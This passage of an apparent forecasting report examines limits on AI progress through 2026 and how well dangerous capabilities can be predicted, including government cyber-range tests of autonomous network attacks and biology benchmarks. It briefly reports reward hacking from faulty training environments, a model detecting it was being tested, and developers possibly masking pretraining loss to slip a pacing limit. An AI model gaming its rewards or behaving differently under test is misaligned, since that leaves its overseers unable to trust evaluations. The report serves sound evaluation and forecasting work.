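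Developers have some spare computing capacity. The AI company xAI trained its Grok 3 model on about 80,000 chips when its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000. By using whole clusters, companies could keep up fivefold growth for another couple of years, though Sevilla and Edelman did not expect them to.

Spending on compute had not slowed by the autumn of 2026. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. These figures include chips that serve customers and run experiments, so they do not show the size of any single training run. Memory is already scarce. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available memory capacity, which is raising phone prices.

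### Data

AI developers may run out of human text because training datasets grow much faster than people write. Datasets that grow 2.7 times a year are 143 times as large after five years, and nobody expects the supply of good writing to grow that much. In 2025, Epoch AI thought that existing public text, together with images, audio and video, would be enough for at least a few more years.

Synthetic data, which models produce, relaxes this limit. Suppose a developer has 10,000 mathematics problems with known answers. A model attempts each one 100 times, and a program checks the results. If a fifth of the attempts succeed, the developer has 200,000 worked solutions to train on. Reinforcement learning also trains models on their own attempts.

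The developer now needs compute for a million attempts, and problems whose answers a program can check. Anthropic has built thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which give a model tasks and score its attempts. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures Anthropic published in December 2026, a scoring error in even one environment can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task properly. Synthetic data is therefore most useful in mathematics and programming, and much less useful for the kind of judgment METR found lacking in its November tests.

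### Electricity

Power for frontier AI can grow more slowly than compute, because newer chips do more operations per unit of electricity and longer training runs spread their energy use over more time. Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to use about 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030 if their demand grows 1.6-fold a year, and said the share could easily pass 2%, which is about what electric vehicles will use.

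The world can produce that much power, but it is harder to get several gigawatts, nearly the average demand of a large city, to one place within a year or two. Developers can reduce the power each site needs by splitting a training run between data centres, which Epoch AI expected them to do more often. Local or national politics could still delay construction. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors feared the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

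### Money

AI companies' revenue has grown quickly enough to make much of their spending plausible, but their plans depend on that growth continuing. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Josh You, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

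Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit in the previous quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a type of debt that can turn into shares. So the operating loss is the better guide to whether customers' payments cover the cost of computing.

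Anthropic's revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still reach 4.7 times its current level in a year. Anthropic needs such growth because it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The company's revenue is consistent with this, but the argument is weaker for later years. Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year. If that kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach $160 billion by the autumn of 2027, $640 billion a year later and about $2.6 trillion in 2029. A $200 billion cluster is much easier to pay for than four more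 years of fourfold growth, which one company could not sustain without an enormous rise in revenue. Growth in spending will therefore probably have to slow before 2030, even if investors remain enthusiastic.

Investors were already less enthusiastic in autumn 2026. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares, though they do not directly stop construction.

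Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending to $500 billion above its 2026 level. The economists surveyed saw little risk of a recession soon, and their most common answer for when the next one would start was 2029 or later. They named a collapse in AI-related spending as the most likely cause of the next recession.

Econbrowser also cites an estimate that the chip maker Nvidia alone accounts for about $700 billion in corporate commitments. The concern is circular financing, in which a supplier helps fund customers who then buy its products. If a customer runs short of money, the supplier can lose both a buyer and an investment. A fall in spending could therefore spread through the industry faster than one would expect from each company's accounts.

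### Whether compute or algorithms matter more

A shortage of money or chips would slow AI progress less if that progress came mainly from better algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), provides new evidence that much of it does. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in capability. It also reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used considerably fewer.

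Outsiders had assumed that new Claude models used more compute. Epoch AI projected training runs of 10^29 operations by 2030, about 1,000 times the size of the largest runs in 2025, which puts the 2025 runs at roughly 10^26. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the largest runs of 2026 would have used about 4.5 × 10^26 operations. Most new Claude models used less than a quarter of that.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes later training as well as pretraining. But a reply there notes that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's statement shows that a company can release very capable models without following the trend in the largest runs each time, but it does not show that the trend has ended.

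This also matters for regulation, because laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, and therefore of how much they contributed to recent progress, vary widely. Ho and colleagues compared the training compute of frontier models with their capability scores, and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Earlier work on the years 2012 to 2023 found a threefold annual fall. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16- to 60-fold annual fall for the years since, by tracking the model that reached each level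 of capability with the least compute so far. One reader objected that this result depends heavily on a few models, especially Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) when they improve efficiency threefold a year, 54% when sixfold and 65% when sixteenfold. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that they account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. Kaplan's figures support the higher estimates. If outsiders overestimated how much compute recent Claude models used, they also underestimated how efficient those models were.

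Epoch AI's claim that compute is the limiting input can still be true despite this, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Kaplan agrees that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The disagreement is mainly about the size of the final training run, which is a poorer guide to capability than Epoch AI's forecasts imply.

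One simple model of this dependence makes algorithmic progress proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the supply of labour and compute stays the same, progress is 46% faster. If both double, it is twice as fast. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the model to question METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers became faster would have good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and after accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half. This estimate assumes that Anthropic acted on that incentive, so figures for its research compute could overturn it.

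Some algorithms also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A real example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over earlier designs grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from having enough compute to use a method well. Davidson thinks this effect is probably small over the few months between a company's internal measurements.

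### How much a compute slowdown would matter

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 27-fold, or about 4.8 doublings a year. If growth in training compute then falls to twofold and algorithms keep improving as before, effective compute still grows 12-fold. That is about 3.6 doublings a year, about three quarters of the former pace.

Effective compute grows even more slowly if algorithmic progress slows too. The table shows its annual growth and, in brackets, how that pace compares with 27-fold growth.

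| Share of algorithmic progress that slows in step with compute | Compute grows 2x a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12x (75%) | 6x (54%) |
| Half | 7.4x (61%) | 2.4x (27%) |
| All | 4.6x (46%) | 1x (0%) |

If ECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the current gain of about 14 points a year would fall to between 6 and 11 points a year in the middle column. The low end would match the pace before reasoning models.

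*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes something close to the bottom row. In its model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Compute and the time horizon both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, and the paper derives from this that their growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

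The model's assumption rules out an intelligence explosion from better software alone, so the model cannot be evidence against one. The model also fits events since 2025 badly. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that algorithmic progress can speed up without faster compute growth. Algorithmic progress could still depend on compute if, as Tadepalli's argument allows, Anthropic moved chips from other uses into research.

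### The loss curves

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how quickly their pretraining has improved. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded with the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. Given the words "I really like", a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the text continues with "chocolate", the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in the test.

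OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732. The typical probability a model gave the correct next token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

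Nearly all of the recent improvement in pretraining loss came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, the loss would reach that range in two and a half to four months at the new pace, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the old one.

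The size of the change is uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement is faulty, and that OpenAI admits its test contains little text. Not all the models divided text into tokens the same way, either, which changes the average loss per token. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

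Anthropic's curve is less dramatic. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. The strongest model released since then, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. Three unreleased models show the clearest sign of acceleration. Their loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year, but three months is a short period for judging a trend. The two companies' losses cannot be compared, because loss depends on the test text and the tokens.

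Neither curve can show how much of the improvement came from compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training operations instead of dates. If the loss fell quickly while compute hardly rose, the improvement would have come from algorithms or better data, and Kaplan's view would be much stronger.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. The table gives the loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index.

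| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below o1 and o3. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Loss fell little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the company's products improved enormously.

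Pachocki wants companies to pace their work by agreeing not to train models below a certain loss until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning could keep making models more capable without crossing that limit. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing the last stage of pretraining, since customers do not pay for low loss. And a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

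The evidence for that last point is preliminary. Anthropic scored four Claude models from the same round of later training for misaligned behaviour, and the score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Kaplan's objection is also useful to forecasters, because a shortage of one input would create the same incentive as a legal limit. A company that cannot afford a larger pretraining run can spend more on reinforcement learning instead.

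### The case for a plateau

The best argument that AI progress will level off is that the very rapid gains of 2025 and 2026 came from changes that companies can make only once.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two on the ECI. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. If AI-assisted research were driving progress faster and faster, the pace should have doubled twice and reached four times the original. What happened looks more like one improvement, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving at two companies at different times. That would undermine the main evidence for a feedback loop and fits Popst's argument that companies were expanding an expensive method from a very low base.

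Larger models can have a similar temporary effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Anthropic may simply have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not repeat with every new model.

Letting models think for longer also gets expensive. OpenAI introduced o1 with charts that show accuracy rising steadily with compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that many people misread these charts. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right can represent ten times as much compute. If each such step added ten points of accuracy and the first ten-point gain cost $1 per question, the next would cost $10 and the one after that $100.

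A lack of funding could turn these limits into a plateau. If new models improve less than investors expect, companies will find it harder to raise money for larger clusters. Researchers would then have less compute for experiments, which would slow the search for better algorithms. This could lead to the case in the bottom right of the table above, where effective compute stops growing.

Some evidence counts against a temporary boost. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when GPT-5 was new, predicted that if the gains from reinforcement learning ended soon, they would put the time horizon less than a year ahead of its older trend. But two years of doubling every 3.6 months puts the horizon almost two years ahead of where doubling every seven months would have taken it. Reinforcement learning also cannot explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026,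 because developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins.

Those who argue for a plateau can answer the point about loss by citing METR, which, according to 机器之心, found that OpenAI's ECI scores had not accelerated nearly as much as its loss. Improvements in pretraining may be producing smaller gains in ability than before, or later training may not yet have made full use of them.

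AI capabilities would plateau completely only if compute stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, and the financial evidence does not suggest that this will happen before 2028. The cloud companies still plan to spend more. If they dropped those plans, data centres already under construction would still add chips for a while, and researchers could run experiments on existing chips. Growth in training compute is much more likely to slow to two or three times a year than to stop. At that slower rate, the best models would still improve faster than they did before 2024 unless most algorithmic progress slowed too.

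## Whether the arrival of a dangerous capability can be predicted

A forecaster who knew exactly how fast compute and algorithms would improve still might not know when a model would first manage a particular dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended company network unaided. Average scores across many tasks are much easier to predict. Suppose the best model solves 40 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, and that number rises by ten a year. Next year's total will be about 50. But if the forecaster doesn't know which of the remaining 60 tasks are easier, they can give each one only a one-in-six chance of being solved next year.

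Safety plans often depend on particular abilities rather than average performance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a top level for cybersecurity called Critical. One way for a model to reach it is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a target with strengthened defences when given only a general goal.

### The emergence debate

In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues noticed that scores on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, jumped suddenly as models got larger. Wei and colleagues discussed such jumps the same year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. If abilities appear this way, tests of today's models give little warning of what larger ones will do.

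In reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed that the jumps depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. The score rises steadily if researchers give credit for each correct digit, but goes from 3% to 17% to 59% if they require all five to be correct.

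Small tests can also make an ability seem to jump. A model that solves a kind of problem 2% of the time will score zero on a 20-question test about two times in three, which makes the ability seem absent. With 200 questions, the model would almost certainly get at least one right.

The reply gave good reason to think that gradual improvement lay behind many sudden jumps. This is of limited help to forecasters, because scoring that gives no credit for partial success is sometimes appropriate, as when an attacker must complete all ten steps to steal a database.

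Later researchers asked which results scale predictably. Owen found in 2024 that forecasters can predict average performance on BIG-Bench from training compute, but not performance on individual tasks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the predictability disappears. They took five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and followed each question through three stages:

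1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next, which determines the loss on that answer.
2. The researchers compare that probability with the probabilities of the other answers on offer.
3. They mark the model right if the correct answer has the highest probability, and wrong otherwise.

On the ARC-Challenge benchmark, the first quantity had a correlation of more than 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After the second stage, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the third stage lowered the correlations further.

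To predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, a forecaster would have to predict the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model gives the correct answer a probability of 20%, up from 10% in a smaller model. Its loss on that answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61, as a scaling law might predict. But if the probability of one wrong answer rises from 8% to 25%, the larger model gets wrong a question that the smaller one got right.

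Schaeffer and colleagues tested small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, not on tasks such as attacking a computer network. Predicting when a model will be able to attack a network is probably at least as hard, because success depends on details of the target that pretraining loss, an average over ordinary text, hardly reflects. This is a reason for caution about Pachocki's estimate of the pretraining loss at which further transformative capabilities will appear.

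### A task with ten steps

Harmful projects are often chains of steps. An intruder may have to find a weakness, steal a password, move to another computer and then reach the data, and one failure can end the attempt. If a task needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, its chance of completing the task is

success = p^10

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
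|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

An improvement that looks slight to someone who tests only single steps can look large to someone who tests only the whole task, because a good model that gets slightly better at each step can go from usually failing the task to usually succeeding.

In principle, a forecaster could measure p, extend its trend and raise the result to the tenth power. This requires a very precise measurement. If a model succeeds in 95 of 100 trials of a step, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Its chance of completing all ten steps is then between 31% and 82%.

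The forecaster also has to know how many steps the task has. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes 77% of five-step tasks, 36% of 20-step tasks and 13% of 40-step tasks.

Steps usually differ in difficulty as well. If nine steps are certain to succeed and the tenth works one time in ten, the average success rate per step is 91%. The formula then predicts 39% for the whole task, but the true figure is 10%. A new model that also solved the hard step would raise the success rate for the whole task from 10% to 100%, a jump that could not have been predicted from the average.

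The formula can underestimate the chance of success. If a model notices its mistakes and can try each step twice, its success rate per step rises from 80% to 96%, and its chance of completing the whole task rises from 11% to 66%. An attacker who can make ten separate attempts, each with an 11% chance of success, has a 68% chance that at least one will work. Whether an attacker can keep trying depends on the target, since a company that notices the first attempt may block the second.

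### Forecasting in two steps

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested a method that does not need the success rate of each step. It predicts a model's general capability first, and then uses that to predict its score on a particular benchmark:

g = c·t + d

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·g + b)))

Here t is the release date, g is the general score and s is the benchmark score. The forecaster estimates a, b, c and d from past results. The logarithm of training compute can replace the date.

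Suppose the general score of the best models rises by 100 points a year, and past models with 1,200 points scored 27% on a benchmark while those with 1,300 scored 50%. If the best model has 1,300 points today, the S-curve predicts 73% next year and 88% the year after. Splitting the forecast helps because there are never many models at the frontier, and forecasters can fit the second formula, which predicts the benchmark score from the general score, to every model tested on the benchmark, including weaker ones.

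Pimpale and colleagues tried two general scores. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across several benchmarks.

They checked the method on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting the formulas to older models and predicting how newer ones would perform, much as Epoch AI later tested its curves. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

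| General score | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date was a better predictor than its training compute in both two-step versions, probably because the date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings for their forecasts, partly because companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models.

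| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast of a strong result | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.0, the level of human experts, in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume good elicitation. With a simple scaffold, the same method predicted only 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 and put the 90% mark almost two years later.

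An error of nine or ten points is small for a forecast of a benchmark average, but it would be large for a forecast of the success rate on each step of a long task. If a forecaster predicted 89% per step, and the true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 98%, the chance of completing a ten-step task would be anywhere from 11% to 82%.

The true errors may also be larger. Some of the periods in the check lasted only two months, so the check shows little about forecasts made a year or more ahead. The formulas also leave out inference compute. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this omission might make their predictions too low, as the survey forecasts of Cybench scores for 2025 were.

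Forecasting dangerous capabilities raises the same difficulty that Epoch AI noted for tests on which models still do no better than guessing. The second formula can be used only once models have some success on the task. Until then, a forecaster can predict general capability but doesn't know how much of it the task requires.

### Cyber: a small network and a hardened one

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models, has tracked AI hacking skills since 2023. Some of its tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help.

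*The Last Ones* is a cyber range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model must complete 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, to extract confidential data from a protected database. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. It gives the model access to the network at the start and deliberately leaves a route to the data. No defenders respond, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

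In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

By the formula for chains, an average of 16 steps would mean a success rate of about 95% per step if the steps had to come in order and were all equally hard. Opus 4.6 should then have finished about one attempt in five, and ten failures in a row would happen only about 8% of the time, so some steps were probably much harder than others. The average was still a useful warning, because a model was getting halfway through an attack that no model had completed.

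The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts. If each step is again assumed equally likely to succeed, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% is enough to double the success rate for the whole range from 30% to 60%. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the first version had never done. A forecaster who waited for new model releases would have missed this improvement.

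Trends in task length did not predict these results well. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives time horizons for shorter hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate rather than METR's usual 50%. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both did much better than either trend predicted.

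The date a forecast gives depends heavily on which trend it uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching 20 hours, the estimated time a human would need to finish The Last Ones, requires 6.2 doublings, which would take more than four years at the November rate and almost two and a half at the February rate. Mythos Preview finished the range about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

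That comparison is unfair to the trend in two ways. Mythos Preview succeeded 30% of the time, rather than the 80% used for the trend. The institute also let it use up to 100 million tokens on the range, 40 times the limit for the shorter tasks, and found that performance was still improving at 100 million. So the date when a model can do a task depends on how reliable it has to be and how much its user will spend on tokens.

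The shorter tasks had also become too easy to be very informative. Only six of them would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The trend did not hold after February, even though it had been fairly solid until then. Leaving out any one earlier model changed the estimated doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute did not plant a route for the models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute,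 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was setting benchmark records by September. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Its failure in all ten attempts is also consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%. The newer model's twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true rate of at least 78%, so the change was large even if GPT-5.6 Sol had some chance of succeeding.

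Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions.
- The network had automated security controls, but no staff watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login details.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

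Without internet access, the models were able to move from a foothold to control of a hardened but unmonitored network. The result does not show whether they could gain that foothold or avoid detection. In the next version, the institute plans to test breaking in separately from moving around the network.

The institute's staff had designed the range and tested earlier models for years, and they expected the range to last. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models beat it the first time anyone tested them on it. Thesis9 reports that the institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year.

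Scores on tests of single skills changed much less. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two OpenAI models. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on tasks that simulate parts of a network attack, from 85% to 100% on finding and using software flaws, and from 51% to 52% on avoiding detection. If an attack had ten steps, and each succeeded independently at the rate for software flaws, the older model would complete it about 20% of the time and the newer one every time.

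That calculation explains how a modest gain in separate skills could turn failure into success, but nobody could have used it to predict the date, because Zero Energy has no planted route and the number of steps was unknown until a model found a way through. Both Astra models also built their own tools and ran their own experiments, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before, so a forecast based only on measurements of known techniques would have missed this.

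Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two results can both be right, because the companies and agencies that run such tests have no shared standard for how strong a hardened target's defences must be. A forecast of when AI will "break into hardened networks" therefore needs to name the test, since it could be right by one test and wrong by the other.

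### Biology: matching a team of virologists

Experts in biology also expected a worrying capability to arrive much later than it did. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One capability they considered was an AI matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

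Most participants did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it in tests published in April 2025. In the cyber case, the institute knew roughly what current models could do and was surprised by the next ones. These forecasters, by contrast, were largely wrong about models that already existed or were about to come out. Testing those models would have corrected the forecast more than a better way of extending trends would have.

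The date when AI matches experts also depends on the test. On ProtocolQA, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% in 2026, below the experts' 54%. A forecast that AI would match experts at troubleshooting "after 2025" would be wrong by the virology test but right by ProtocolQA. Both are written tests, so neither result shows when AI can guide someone through the physical work.

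The participants also made a conditional forecast, which can remain useful even when the predicted date is wrong. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including this one. The early result from o3 means that one of the conditions for the higher figure was met years before most participants expected, though it does not show whether either percentage is right.

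The Forecasting Research Institute's later paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial in which the research group Active Site tested whether access to language models helps beginners do molecular biology in a real laboratory. While the trial was running, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results and to state how different results would change their estimates of risk. Recording these answers in advance makes it harder for anyone to decide afterwards that they had expected the result all along, or that it doesn't matter.

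### Dates, ranges and warning signs

Forecasters can reasonably predict when models will reach a given average score on a benchmark if models already solve part of it and the date is a few months away. An error of ten points may then move the date by a few months. The two-step method is good enough for this if the forecaster states how much elicitation and inference compute the forecast assumes.

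For a dangerous task with known steps, forecasters can usually give only a range of dates for when a model will be able to do it, and that range may be wide. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on each step and this failure rate halves every six months. The model will complete the task half the time in about nine months if there are ten steps, or in about 19 months if there are 30. If it can try each step twice, it can already complete the ten-step version more than half the time. The same measurements are therefore consistent with dates from now to about a year and a half away, depending on the number of steps and whether the model can retry them.

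Forecasters could not do even that much for Zero Energy, because nobody knew the steps and no earlier model had solved it. They had only warning signs. Mythos Preview had beaten an easier network, scores on single skills were close to 100%, and models did better whenever testers gave them more tokens. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. That warning was useful, but it came from tests of a finished model, too late to forecast when someone would build such a model.

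The AI Security Institute says its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Testers can get earlier warning by recording how far a model gets, not only whether it finishes, as they do with the milestones in The Last Ones. Even then the warning may be short, since only about five months separated the first success on that range from the first on Zero Energy. A company that needs a year to strengthen its network would have had to begin well before the success on The Last Ones.

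Once one model has an ability, it is easier to estimate when others will have it. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier, and it has since measured smaller gaps. If the lag is six to ten months from September 2026, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between March and July 2027. The institute cautions that its measurements do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps, so this range could be wrong.

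## Whether tests show what a model can do

Every warning sign described so far came from a test, and tests can miss abilities. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it can do so under at least one set of conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had unclear instructions, too little time or no access to a tool it needed. A fair test result is therefore a lower bound on how well the model could do the same tasks.

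### What raises a score without new pretraining

Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hard programming problems on its first attempt. Testers can raise that number without repeating the expensive pretraining stage:

- They can improve the prompt, for example by adding a few solved problems.
- They can give the model tools, such as a web browser or a way to run its own code.
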